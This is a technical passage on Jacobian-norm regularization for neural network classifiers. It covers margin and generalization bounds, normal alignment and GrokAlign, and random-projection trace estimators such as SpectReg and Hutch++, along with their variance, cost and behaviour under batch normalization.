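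Suppose every training example has a margin larger than γ, and the input space is covered with balls of radius γ/2. Two points in the same ball are at most γ apart, so the network gives a new input the same label as any training example in its ball. Dividing each ball by true class produces K cells in total, and the network makes no errors in a cell that contains a training example. Errors can occur only in the empty cells, and with enough training examples, few new inputs will fall there. For n training examples, the generalization error is at most √(2K log 2 / n), plus a small term that depends on the required confidence level.

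K is the number of classes times the covering number, which is the number of balls that the cover needs. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the covering number is at most (2A/γ)^k, where A is a constant that describes the surface. The main term becomes

√( 2 log 2 · C · (2A/γ)^k / n )

and is proportional to γ^(−k/2)/√n. On a 10-dimensional surface, doubling the margin divides it by 2⁵ = 32. Getting the same reduction from more data would take 1,024 times as many examples.

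The bound's absolute values are much less useful. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and k = 10, the main term drops below 1 only when γ exceeds about 0.88A. By the same covering formula, one ball of radius A covers all the data. The margin would have to be nearly as large as that radius, which is implausible for a dataset with ten classes. At smaller margins, the bound allows an error rate of 100% or more. It supports the claim that larger margins help but does not estimate how much they help a real image classifier.

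### The Jacobian in a neighborhood

To bring in J, Sokolić and colleagues use an exact identity. For any two inputs x and x′, the change f(x′) − f(x) equals the average of J along the line between them, multiplied by x′ − x. Let x′ be the boundary point nearest to x, where the gap is zero. The gap at x is then at most √2 times the largest spectral norm on the line times the margin, so

margin ≥ logit gap / (√2 · max ‖J(x′)‖₂)

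where the maximum is over all points x′ no farther from x than the margin. The version that Sokolić and colleagues print is twice as large, because their proof assigns length one to a vector of length two. The correction does not change how the generalization bound depends on γ.

The radius of this neighborhood is the margin, which is not known in advance. Fixing a radius R avoids this circularity. If ‖J‖₂ is at most B everywhere within distance R of x, the margin is at least the smaller of R and gap/(√2B). In the one-input example, B is 28.3 on the steep part, which guarantees a margin of at least 0.1. The true margin is almost 0.2, whereas the first-order bound gave 4.

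Neither the margin bound nor the generalization bound contains the network's depth or width. Older bounds use the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which can be very large. For a network with four square weight matrices of width 784, each with perpendicular rows of length one, the product of the spectral norms is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is about 615,000.

The penalty enforces much less than the theorem requires. The theorem requires a bound on J throughout a neighborhood of every training example, and a single example with a small margin weakens its conclusion. The penalty is an average over the examples, evaluated only at the examples themselves. Sokolić and colleagues present the theorem's condition as a rationale for regularization. They chose the Frobenius norm because computing the gradient of the spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition, which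 takes too long.

An experiment by Sokolić and colleagues shows why the neighborhood of the training points matters. They trained networks of two to five fully connected layers on 5,000 digits, with each row of weights held at a fixed length and no other regularization. Deeper and wider networks were more accurate on test images. The largest spectral norm of J over the training images fell with depth and width, which they offer as the likely explanation for the higher accuracy. But the largest spectral norm over the test images rose with depth, so a small J at the training points evidently did not keep J small everywhere else that the data lie.

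The choice of output also matters. Sokolić and colleagues take J after the softmax by default, so scaling up the logits can shrink the penalty. With two classes and a gap of 4, doubling the logits makes the softmax Jacobian at that point 26 times smaller. It also lowers the cross-entropy, so the classification loss no longer counteracts the change of scale. The decision boundary does not move, but the probabilities change twice as fast there. A bound on J over the whole neighborhood would reflect this increase, but a penalty at the training example does not.

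### Normal alignment

For piecewise-linear networks, Walker and colleagues determine which Jacobian J is best under a fixed limit on its norm. In these networks, f(x) = J(x)x + b(x), where b(x) is the offset of the linear map in the region around x.

Leave the offset out for a moment and split each row of J into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. The perpendicular part has no effect on f(x), because its product with x is zero, but it adds to the Frobenius norm. Removing it leaves the logits unchanged and frees some of the budget, which the network can spend on a larger gap. The best J therefore has the form

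J(x) = a xᵀ

where a is a vector with one entry per class. Every row is a multiple of the input, and J has rank one. Walker and colleagues call a classifier normal-aligned if its Jacobian has this form at every training point. For cross-entropy with ten classes, the row of the correct class is 3t times x and each of the other nine rows is −t/3 times x, for some positive t. The gradient of the correct logit then looks like the image itself.

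Their first theorem is that a normal-aligned classifier minimizes the training loss under the constraint ‖J‖_F² + ‖b‖² ≤ α at every training point. The proof treats the offset b as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The loss must be convex, non-negative and differentiable. The dataset must also be sparse, in the sense that the loss on one training example can be changed without changing it on any other, using only normal-aligned classifiers that the model can represent.

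The sparsity assumption is the hardest to satisfy. It suits arithmetic problems and small datasets, where examples differ widely, better than large image collections. When Walker and colleagues trained on 2,000 digits and added altered copies, alignment fell as the rotations, shifts and noise grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, higher-capacity networks aligned more for a given amount of data.

The second theorem concerns robustness. In a linear model without offsets, the distance from x to the boundary with class k is

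|(J_y − J_k)x| / ‖J_y − J_k‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between x and the difference of the rows. The size of J cancels out, as the argument about halving the logits implies that it must. Only the direction of the rows is left, and the largest possible distance is ‖x‖, which a normal-aligned model attains. The corresponding perturbation is −x, which turns the image into a blank one and makes all the logits zero.

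Walker and colleagues also consider all linear models with offsets that classify x correctly and satisfy |b_y − b_k| ≤ κ‖J_y − J_k‖ for every wrong class k. No such model has a margin above ‖x‖ + κ. They state that the classifier from the first theorem reaches this maximum. For that classifier, |b_y − b_k| / ‖J_y − J_k‖ = 1/‖x‖, so the claim is correct when κ = 1/‖x‖. A larger κ allows models with larger offsets and larger margins.

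Given the alignment result, the Jacobian penalty has a more specific effect than making J small. It shrinks the perpendicular part of J, which cross-entropy does not act on because that part does not affect the output at x. Removing the perpendicular part raises the ratio of gap to norm in the margin bound.

It is unclear how much this helps a real network, because the second theorem describes only the linear map that applies at x, not the maps in neighboring regions. Walker and colleagues construct a normal-aligned network that illustrates the problem. All inputs are scaled to length one, and each training example has its own hidden unit, which is active only close to that example. If the most similar other example has an inner product of m with x, the unit switches off after a step of (1 − m)/2 from x toward the origin. For m = 0.98 this distance is 0.01. The logits are all equal there,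 as they are wherever no unit is active. The network is perfectly aligned at its training points, but it has tiny margins and assigns no meaningful label to most new inputs. It falls short of the second theorem's maximum because its offsets counteract the gap.

### Why a zero Jacobian is not the goal

If J is zero at x, the gap comes entirely from the offset b and is at most √2‖b‖. Weight decay limits the size of b, so a larger gap requires a nonzero J. Walker and colleagues tested this on 1,000 digits, combining adversarial training, weight decay and Jacobian penalties of different weights. With small penalty weights, the norm of J rose during training while the offsets leveled off. Only large penalty weights drove J to zero, and accuracy then fell severely.

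### GrokAlign

Walker and colleagues based a training method, GrokAlign, on the first theorem. In practice, it is the Jacobian penalty with a randomized estimate of the norm. They applied it to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on test data only after much more training. They compared it with Grokfast and OrthoGrad, which modify the gradients. For each method, they counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, until test accuracy passed a threshold, and averaged the counts over ten random initializations.

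| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast | OrthoGrad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among 40,000 | 148 | 148 | 59 (2 runs of 10) | 97 |
| Parity of three bits among 40 | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 runs of 10) | 242 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 run of 10) | never | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 | never | 166 |

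GrokAlign passed the threshold in every run, was 1.5 to 20 times as fast as ordinary training, and was the only method that helped on all five tasks. On MNIST, however, the threshold was only 80% accuracy. To produce grokking there, Walker and colleagues used 1,024 images and multiplied the initial weights by 4. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers and no biases, this scaling makes the initial Jacobian 4⁴ = 256 times larger. Penalizing the Jacobian directly undoes the change that caused the delay, so the speed-up may not carry over to networks with ordinary initial weights.

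They also tried penalizing only the perpendicular part of J, which follows most directly from the theory, and penalizing the nuclear norm (the sum of the stretch factors), which favors low rank. On MNIST, the plain Frobenius penalty produced the most alignment.

Walker and colleagues found evidence that alignment goes with robustness in a different kind of model, the recursive feature machine, which is a kernel method that learns which input features to weight. When they initialized these models with the covariance matrix of the data, average alignment on a collection of tabular datasets rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the success rate of a gradient attack fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. Test accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%. The models had no Jacobian penalty, so the result is only indirect evidence about the penalty.

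### Lower bounds for random networks

The formula ‖x‖ · |cos θ| also gives an idea of how fragile a network is before training. For a random direction in I dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√I, so a random linear classifier has a margin of about ‖x‖/√I. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of the maximum margin, ‖x‖, which occurs when the direction is parallel to x. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that convolutional networks with random weights are about as fragile as random linear classifiers.

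The proof rests on a lower bound for the Jacobian of the convolutional layers. With high probability, for t layers with N output values in total,

‖J‖_F² ≥ ½(0.1c²)^t · N

where c depends on the activation function. The average squared length of a row is therefore at least a constant that does not shrink as the input grows. A final layer with random weights combines the N values into one number, whose sign is the predicted class. The gradient of this number also has at least a constant length, while the number itself is at most a constant. A step of constant length against the gradient should then be enough to change the sign.

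So far this is a first-order argument like that of Jakubovitz and Giryes, except that it gives an upper rather than a lower limit on the margin. The paper then proves, as theirs does not, that the gradient barely changes over a step of this length when the input is large. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of constant length flips the prediction. If most input values are not close to zero, ‖x‖ grows as the square root of the number of inputs, I, so the step's length is about 1/√I of ‖x‖.

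The constants are very small. For a three-layer network with a smooth version of ReLU and c² = 1/4, the guaranteed average squared row length is about 0.000008. The theorem therefore establishes how the margin scales with input size but is little help in estimating the margin of a network of a particular size. It requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU itself.

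The result means that a network initially has gradients that are large relative to its output. Shrinking the final layer's initial weights does not help, because it shrinks the gradients and the output in proportion. Any robustness has to come from training. The theorem covers only untrained networks, so it does not limit what a penalty on J can achieve by the end of training.

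## How random projections estimate the Frobenius norm

The exact Jacobian penalty takes a lot of compute because standard frameworks use reverse-mode differentiation, which runs the network forward and then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. A backward pass starts from a vector w with one weight per logit and returns wᵀJ, a weighted sum of the rows of J. Setting w to 1 for one class and 0 for the others returns a single row. The exact norm therefore takes C backward passes, one per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Training then has to differentiate the result again with respect to the parameters. Forward-mode differentiation doesn't help, because each pass returns a weighted sum of columns, and J has 784 columns for a digit image.

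Hoffman and colleagues derive an exact, closed formula, which they call cyclopropagation, for the penalty's gradient in fully connected networks. Its matrix products carry C columns, one per class, through the layers, so the arithmetic still grows with the number of classes. Their main method is approximate but needs only a single backward pass.

### One pass instead of C

Let v be a random vector with one entry per class, mean zero and identity covariance, so that its entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The squared length of vᵀJ is

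‖vᵀJ‖² = Σ_c Σ_k v_c v_k (J_c · J_k)

where J_c is row c of J. When c and k differ, v_c v_k averages to zero. When they coincide, it averages to 1 and leaves ‖J_c‖². Hence

E‖vᵀJ‖² = Σ_c ‖J_c‖² = ‖J‖_F²

This is the same cancellation as in the identity for input noise, with the random vector now in the space of logits.

Computing vᵀJ does not require J. Since v does not depend on x,

vᵀJ = ∂(v · f(x))/∂x

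and v · f(x) is a single number, whose gradient takes one backward pass. A training program computes the logits, draws v, forms v · f(x), takes the gradient with respect to the input and squares its length. For a batch, it adds up these numbers over all the examples before the backward pass. As long as each example's logits depend only on its own input, that one pass still returns a separate gradient for every example.

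The program then adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates the total with respect to the parameters θ. The distribution of v does not depend on θ, so the expected gradient of the estimate equals the gradient of the exact penalty. An unbiased gradient is enough for stochastic gradient descent, which already uses noisy gradients from random batches.

For the matrix J = [[3, 0], [0, 1]], the squared length of vᵀJ is 9v₁² + v₂². Its average is 10, the squared Frobenius norm of J, but the draw v = (0.5, 1.2) gives 3.7 and the draw v = (−1.6, 0.3) gives 23.1.

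### From trace estimation to SpectReg

The squared Frobenius norm of J is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of JJᵀ, and ‖vᵀJ‖² equals vᵀ(JJᵀ)v. Averaging vᵀAv over random vectors v is a standard way to estimate the trace of a matrix A that is too large to write out but easy to multiply by a vector. This method is usually called Hutchinson's estimator, after a 1989 paper. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, credit the modern form to Girard in 1987 and point to versions in quantum physics from the 1970s. Girard used Gaussian vectors, which Hutchinson replaced with vectors of random signs in his work on fitting smoothing splines to large datasets.

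Varga and colleagues brought the idea to classifiers in 2017 under the name SpectReg, short for spectral regularization. The name comes from the fact that ‖vᵀJ‖ cannot exceed the spectral norm of J when v has length one. This lower bound can be very loose. For a rank-one J with ten classes, the root-mean-square length of vᵀJ is less than a third of the spectral norm. Despite the name, the squared length estimates the squared Frobenius norm up to a constant factor, as Varga and colleagues prove.

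Hoffman and colleagues analyzed the error two years later. They draw v uniformly from the vectors of length one, by dividing a Gaussian vector by its length. The covariance of such a vector is the identity divided by C, so the identity needs an extra factor:

‖J‖_F² = C · E‖vᵀJ‖²

This is their equation 7. Equation 8, which averages over several projections, omits the factor C, while their Algorithm 1 includes it. Code written from equation 8 would apply a penalty ten times too weak on MNIST and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet for the same λ. Similarly, SpectReg's written definition divides a Gaussian vector by √C, which makes the penalty C times smaller, but its published code omits this division.

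### How noisy a single projection is

A uniformly random direction has the same distribution in every set of perpendicular axes, so v can be measured along the axes of JJᵀ. With s_1, …, s_C for the stretch factors of J, the estimate becomes C Σ_i s_i²v_i². For a random vector of length one, v_i⁴ averages 3/(C(C + 2)) and v_i²v_j² averages 1/(C(C + 2)) when i and j differ. Squaring the estimate, averaging and subtracting ‖J‖_F⁴ gives the variance that Hoffman and colleagues obtain by a longer route:

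variance = 2C/(C + 2) · Tr((JJᵀ)²) − 2/(C + 2) · ‖J‖_F⁴

Here Tr((JJᵀ)²) is the sum of the s_i⁴. It is at most ‖J‖_F⁴, and it reaches that value only when a single stretch factor is nonzero. Dividing by the squared mean gives

relative variance ≤ 2(C − 1)/(C + 2)

With ten classes, the limit is 18/12 = 1.5, so a rank-one J gives a relative standard deviation of 1.22, and the typical error of one projection is larger than the quantity it estimates. The noise falls as the stretch factors become more equal. The relative standard deviation is 0.82 with two equal nonzero stretch factors, 0.41 with five, and zero with ten, because every direction then gives the same length. With 1,000 classes, the worst case rises only to 1.41.

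The estimator is noisiest when the Jacobian has rank one. Walker and colleagues prove that rank-one Jacobians are optimal under a norm constraint, so training may push the Jacobian toward rank one, and the estimator could become noisier as training goes on.

In practice, the penalty is averaged over a batch, which removes most of this noise. Hoffman and colleagues expect the error to fall as 1/√(nB), where n is the number of projections and B is the batch size. For 100 examples with similar rank-one Jacobians, the relative standard deviation is about 0.12 with one projection per example and about 0.07 with three.

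This reduction requires a separate random vector for each example. Hoffman and colleagues' algorithm draws one per example, but the published SpectReg code draws a single vector for the whole batch. If all the Jacobians in the batch are alike, a shared vector makes the same error on each, and the relative standard deviation stays near its single-example value. In that case, only averaging over training steps reduces the noise. The examples must also contribute about equally to the total squared norm. If one of 100 rank-one Jacobians accounts for half of that total, the relative standard deviation is 0.62 instead of 0.12.

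The variance formula describes the value of the penalty, but training uses its gradient. For each parameter, the gradient of the estimate is itself a random estimate of the trace of JJᵀ's derivative with respect to that parameter. This derivative can have positive and negative eigenvalues that nearly cancel in the trace but not in the variance, so the relative error of the gradient estimate has no general upper limit. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) measures gradient errors of this kind for a different trace term, in a generative model of digits. The errors shrank as the batch grew, and one random vector per example was generally enough for good performance.

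### The square root is too small

Averaging squared lengths gives an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖_F², but its square root underestimates ‖J‖_F on average, because the square root function flattens as its argument grows. If ‖J‖_F² is 10 and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 18, the square roots of the estimates average 2.83, while √10 is 3.16. For a rank-one J with ten classes, the square root of a single unit-sphere estimate is 18% too small on average.

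Taking the square root last mostly avoids the problem. Jakubovitz and Giryes take it after summing over the training examples, so for 100 similar examples the bias would be at most about 0.2%. A penalty on the unsquared length for each example would favor low rank as well as a small norm. With Gaussian vectors and ten classes, the average length is 0.80‖J‖_F for a rank-one J and 0.98‖J‖_F for a J with equal stretch factors.

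### Choosing the random vector

Any random vector v with E[vvᵀ] = I gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance depends on the choice of vector. The table gives the variance of one projection for four such choices and, for C = 10, the relative standard deviation in three cases. In the dominant-row case, J has the normal-aligned form for cross-entropy, in which the correct class's row is nine times as long as each of the others.

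| Random vector v | Variance | Rank one, rows of equal length | Rank one, dominant row | Perpendicular rows of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 Σ_(c,k) (J_c · J_k)² | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Uniform direction, length √C | 2C/(C + 2) · Tr((JJᵀ)²) − 2/(C + 2) · ‖J‖_F⁴ | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Random signs | 2 Σ_(c≠k) (J_c · J_k)² | 1.34 | 0.61 | 0 |
| One random class, weight √C | C Σ_c ‖J_c‖⁴ − ‖J‖_F⁴ | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |

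Gaussian vectors vary in length from draw to draw, which adds noise to the estimate. Fixing the length removes this noise, so sampling a uniformly random direction always gives a lower variance. Epperly and colleagues therefore advise against Gaussian vectors for plain trace estimation, but Varga and colleagues saw no difference in practice between training with Gaussian and normalized vectors.

With random signs, v_c² is always 1, so all the noise comes from pairs of rows that are not perpendicular. Martinsson and Tropp (2020), in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, note that signs have the lowest variance of any such vector with independent entries. A uniform direction can have lower variance than signs in the first case because its entries are not independent.

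If the estimator draws one class at random, it returns the squared length of that class's row in the Jacobian, times C. This works well when all the rows have similar lengths. When only one row is nonzero, the relative standard deviation is √(C − 1), which is 3 for ten classes and about 32 for ImageNet. Epperly and colleagues warn against using random coordinate vectors like these unless the structure of the matrix suits them. Varga and colleagues tried this variant on classifiers and found that it improved on their baselines but performed worse than SpectReg.

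When each example has several projections, making their vectors perpendicular reduces the variance of the estimate. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* shows that for K uniform directions this multiplies the variance by (C − K)/(C − 1), and C perpendicular vectors give the exact norm. With three projections, ten classes and a rank-one J, the relative standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.62. With 1,000 classes, the variance factor is 0.998 because random directions in so many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

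Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher (2013), in *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators*, prove that 6 ln(2/δ)/ε² sign vectors or 8 ln(2/δ)/ε² Gaussian vectors are enough to estimate the norm for a single image with a relative error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 10% with 95% probability, that is about 2,200 or 2,950 projections, more than the 1,000 backward passes needed to compute the exact norm for ImageNet. They caution that the bounds are loose for many matrices. A second bound for Gaussian vectors is inversely proportional to the stable rank of J, so it guarantees good accuracy from few projections only when many directions contribute substantially to the norm.

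A rough estimate needs far fewer projections. Epperly and colleagues show that, for any matrix, the estimate from one Gaussian projection is within a factor of ten of the true Frobenius norm with at least 92.0% probability. Two projections raise this minimum to 99.0%, and three raise it to 99.9%. This accuracy is enough to tell a very large Jacobian from a very small one, but not to compare two similar networks on one image.

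### The loss gradient is also a projection

The oldest relative of the penalty, double backpropagation, dates from 1991 and penalizes the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Varga and colleagues show that this gradient, Jᵀ(p − y), is also a projection of J. With y as the vector that marks the correct class, the cross-entropy is

ℓ = −y · f(x) + log Σ_k e^(f_k)

and its derivative with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, the softmax probability minus the label. These weights take the place of v, but they are not random. They put most weight on the correct class and on the wrong classes that the network considers likely, which are the logits that matter most for an error. They also shrink as the fit improves. With two classes and even odds, the weights are −0.5 and 0.5. At a logit gap of 4, they are −0.018 and 0.018, so the same J contributes about 770 times less to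 the penalty.

The loss-gradient penalty therefore has little effect on examples that the network classifies confidently, however large J is there. It also falls as the network becomes more confident. Doubling logits that are 4 apart doubles J but makes the weights 54 times smaller, so the loss gradient becomes 27 times shorter while the decision boundary stays where it was. The Jacobian penalty on the logits instead falls when the logits are scaled down.

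The two penalties are closer early in training. If all the probabilities are 1/C, averaging over the C possible labels gives E[(p − y)(p − y)ᵀ] = (I − 11ᵀ/C)/C, where 1 is a vector of ones. C times the squared length of the loss gradient then estimates the Jacobian penalty for the logits with their mean subtracted. The match breaks down as the network becomes more confident.

### Lower-variance estimators

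Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, reduce the noise by computing the largest part of the trace exactly. Their algorithm has a budget of m products of the matrix A with a vector and spends it in three equal parts:

1. It multiplies A by random sign vectors. The results lean toward the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, and the algorithm computes a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them.
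2. It multiplies A by Q and computes the trace of QᵀAQ exactly.
3. It removes the directions in Q from new random vectors and uses them to estimate the rest of the trace in the ordinary way.

The ordinary estimator is noisiest when a few eigenvalues dominate, and Q captures those eigenvalues. Hutch++ needs on the order of 1/ε products to reach a relative error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for the ordinary estimator.

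For the Jacobian penalty, A is JJᵀ. To find a direction q for Q, we draw a vector s of random signs, compute Jᵀs with a backward pass, and multiply the result by J with a forward-mode pass. The other two steps need only the lengths of qᵀJ and of one further projection, each of which takes one backward pass. The smallest version therefore takes three backward passes and one forward-mode pass per example. It is exact for a rank-one J, whereas the average of four ordinary projections has a relative standard deviation of 0.61. It has no advantage when the stretch factors of J are equal, because a single uniform direction is already exact.

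Between these extremes, the ordinary estimator has the better guarantee when there are few products. Epperly and colleagues bound the relative mean squared error of Hutch++ by 1/(sr) for 4r + 2 + s products, where r and s are whole numbers that set how the algorithm divides its work. With seven products, the resulting bound on the root-mean-square error is as large as the trace itself, compared with 0.53 times the trace for seven ordinary Gaussian projections. Hutch++ has the better guarantee only from 13 products on, but ten backward passes are enough to compute the exact answer for a ten-class problem.

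Hutch++ cannot run with one or two projections, and with three it helps mainly when J is close to rank one. Averaging over a batch lowers the noise without extra passes per example, so Hutch++ is unlikely to be worthwhile in training. It is better suited to measuring the norm at a single input when there are many classes. XTrace, a later refinement that Epperly and colleagues describe, uses every random vector both to find the dominant directions and to estimate the remainder. It was more accurate than Hutch++ in their test on a matrix with quickly falling eigenvalues, but it also needs two products per vector.

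### Estimating other norms

The spectral norm of J is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. The power method estimates that eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JJᵀ until the direction with the largest eigenvalue dominates. Each step takes one backward-mode and one forward-mode pass. Epperly and colleagues say that a few steps from a Gaussian vector give a satisfactory estimate, so Varga and colleagues were too pessimistic in calling even an approximation of the spectral norm infeasible.

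Another option is to penalize the length of the longest row of J. To first order, a perturbation of length r changes no single logit by more than r times that length. The difference of two rows is at most twice as long as the longest row, so

margin ≥ logit gap / (2 · longest row)

In the earlier example of ten perpendicular rows, this bound is 1.58, between the Frobenius bound of 0.71 and the exact distance of 2.24.

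Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, estimate the length of the longest row with the TwINEst algorithm. The squared row lengths are the diagonal entries of JJᵀ. For a vector v of random signs, entry c of JJᵀv, multiplied by v_c, equals ‖J_c‖² plus terms that average to zero. TwINEst averages these products over several sign vectors, picks the class c with the largest average and computes row J_c exactly. Noise in the averages therefore affects the answer only if it leads to the wrong row, and the answer never exceeds the true maximum. The number of vectors that guarantees the right row grows as one over the squared gap between the two largest distinct squared row lengths. When that gap is small, however, picking the second-longest row causes only a small error.

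Tsyganov and colleagues designed TwINEst as an alternative to an adaptive power method that can converge to the wrong value. On the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 1]], the power method returns 1 instead of 2 for about 30% of random starts, while TwINEst is exact with one sign vector because the rows are perpendicular. How much computation TwINEst saves depends on the number of classes. Each sign vector takes a backward pass and a forward-mode pass, so with ten classes and five or more vectors, computing every row exactly takes fewer passes.

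Computing the nuclear norm, the sum of the stretch factors, directly requires J and its singular value decomposition. For a network that maps one color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to another, J alone would take up nearly 40 terabytes. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, avoid both by cutting the network into two blocks, f(x) = g(h(x)). The chain rule gives J = J_g J_h, and

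‖J‖_* ≤ ½(‖J_g‖_F² + ‖J_h‖_F²)

where ‖J‖_* is the nuclear norm. For a single matrix, splitting each stretch factor evenly between the two blocks turns this into an equality. Scarvelis and Solomon prove that the two penalties lead to the same minimum total loss when g and h can be any smooth functions. For a particular network, the right side is only an upper bound.

They estimate both Frobenius norms from the input-noise identity, which requires no differentiation with respect to the input. For Gaussian noise ε of small variance σ² at the input of a block,

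‖J_h‖_F² ≈ ‖h(x + ε) − h(x)‖² / σ²

The penalty then requires as little as one extra evaluation of each block. The method also works for the ordinary Jacobian penalty, with f in place of h. For rank-one J, it is about as noisy as a Gaussian projection in logit space. Unlike a projection, it is also biased by the curvature of the function. For smooth functions, this bias shrinks as σ².

The right side of the inequality is half of a layer-by-layer penalty with squared norms and two layers. In the earlier example with J_1 = [[10, 0], [0, 1]] and J_2 = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], the right side equals 51, while the nuclear norm of J is 1. Training can close the gap by removing from J_1 the direction that J_2 discards. A layer-by-layer penalty of this kind therefore limits the size of J and also pushes J toward low rank.

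## Training with the estimator, its accuracy and its cost

The random-projection estimate adds only a few lines to an ordinary training loop. Hoffman and colleagues give the algorithm, and Facebook's *jacobian_regularizer*, the library that accompanies their paper, implements it in PyTorch, a common framework for training neural networks. For a penalty of λ‖J‖_F², one training step on a batch of B examples runs as follows:

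```
x, y = next batch                      # B inputs and their labels
z = f(x)                               # B × C logits
v = B × C draws from a standard normal distribution
v = v with each row divided by its length
s = sum of all entries of v * z        # one number for the whole batch
g = gradient of s with respect to x    # one gradient per example
R = C * (sum of squared entries of g) / B
loss = average cross-entropy of (z, y) + λ * R
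update θ with the gradient of loss with respect to θ
```

Because g depends on the weights θ, the second differentiation, with respect to θ, must go through the calculation of g. The framework must therefore record the first backward pass as well as the forward pass. If it records only the forward pass, it treats g as a constant, and the penalty raises the reported loss without affecting the updates. The framework must also track the inputs as variables, which ordinary training does not require.

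To use several projections, the program repeats the lines from v to R and averages the results. The library uses one projection by default, and Facebook says one should be enough for any reasonable batch size. In the library's example, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units trains for five epochs with one projection. It reaches 97.0% accuracy, and half the squared norm of J falls from 3.66 to 0.98 on small random batches of test digits.

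### Batch normalization

The single sum s works for the whole batch only if each input affects only its own logits. Batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers, breaks this condition. During training, it normalizes each hidden unit using its mean and variance over the batch, so every example's logits depend on every input.

Write J_βα for the derivative of example β's logits with respect to input α. The backward pass now returns Σ_β v_βᵀJ_βα for input α. If each example has its own random vector, the products between different examples average to zero, and R estimates

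(1/B) Σ_α Σ_β ‖J_βα‖_F²

This sum includes each input's influence on the other examples in the batch. That influence disappears at inference, when the network uses a fixed mean and variance. The error is probably small. For a single normalized linear unit and a batch of size B, the sum is (B − 2)/B times the fixed-statistics value, which makes it 2% too low for a batch of 100.

Sharing one random vector across the whole batch does much more harm, because the products between examples no longer cancel. A unit's normalized values always add up to zero over the batch, so if a linear output layer follows directly, the logits add up to a constant and the estimated penalty is exactly zero, however large J is. With a ReLU in between and normally distributed values, the estimate for one unit is about 18% of the correct value.

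The published SpectReg code of Varga and colleagues shares its vector in this way. On 2,000 digits, SpectReg raised their plain network's accuracy from 96.99% to 97.59%, but the batch-normalized version's accuracy rose only from 96.89% to 96.94%. The shared vector may have contributed to this smaller gain, but it can't be the whole explanation. The loss-gradient penalty, which uses no random vector, did not help the batch-normalized network either, and SpectReg improved a batch-normalized network on CIFAR-10.

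### Exact and estimated training compared

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with the exact penalty and with estimates of it from one and three random projections. They used batches of 100, λ = 0.01 and five runs per setting. Throughout training, the three versions showed negligible differences in test accuracy and in the norm of J on test images. That norm ended at 1.1 with the penalty and 32.9 with no regularization.

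Momentum, like the averaging over each batch, helps explain why the noise matters so little. Hoffman and colleagues used momentum of 0.9, which averages each update with earlier ones. If the noise is independent from step to step, this averaging reduces it by a further factor of about four.

The comparison by Varga and colleagues is a harder test, because they used batches of 50 and their published code shares one vector per batch. They trained ten times with each method, each time on a new random set of 2,000 digits. Accuracy averaged 97.79% with the projection and 97.76% with the exact norm. Based on the spread between runs, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.09 to 0.15 percentage points, so the projection is unlikely to reduce accuracy by more than a tenth of a point on this task.

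Both experiments have only ten classes. Hoffman and colleagues also trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with one run per penalty weight, and Tsyganov and colleagues used one projection on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but neither group reports a comparison with the exact penalty on these datasets. The variance formula gives a worst-case relative error of only about 0.09 for 1,000 classes and Hoffman and colleagues' ImageNet batches of 256, although the error of the gradient could be larger. Training an ImageNet network with the exact penalty would take about a thousand times as long as ordinary training, but comparing exact and estimated gradients at a few saved checkpoints would be feasible.

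The two comparisons measure clean accuracy and, in one case, the norm of J. A second gap is that neither tests whether training with the estimator gives the same accuracy under attack as training with the exact norm.

### Time and memory

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) counts the multiplications of a vector by a layer's weights or their transpose, which take most of the time in a typical network. For L layers, an ordinary training step needs 2L − 1 of these multiplications. Adding a penalty with one projection raises the count to 5L − 2 in general, or to 4L − 1 for a ReLU network if the penalty acts on the logits.

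The larger count assumes that the program computes the gradients of the loss and the penalty separately. The pseudocode instead adds the two terms and differentiates the total, so both are backpropagated together. This reduces the count for the general case to 4L − 1 as well. A training step should therefore take about twice as long with the penalty as without it.

Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty slowed training by a factor of about 1.3 for their digit classifier on a single NVIDIA GP100 graphics processor. The largest slowdown they measured was a factor of about 2, for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 figure matches the count. The digit classifier's is lower, probably because fixed overheads, which the penalty does not increase, take up much of each step in a small network.

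Computing the exact penalty is far slower than estimating it. For a ReLU network with L layers and C classes, Etmann gives an algorithm that needs 2L − 1 + 2CL multiplications, about a third fewer than the direct method. With 18 layers, this is still about 11 times as many as ordinary training needs for ten classes, and about 1,030 times as many for 1,000 classes.

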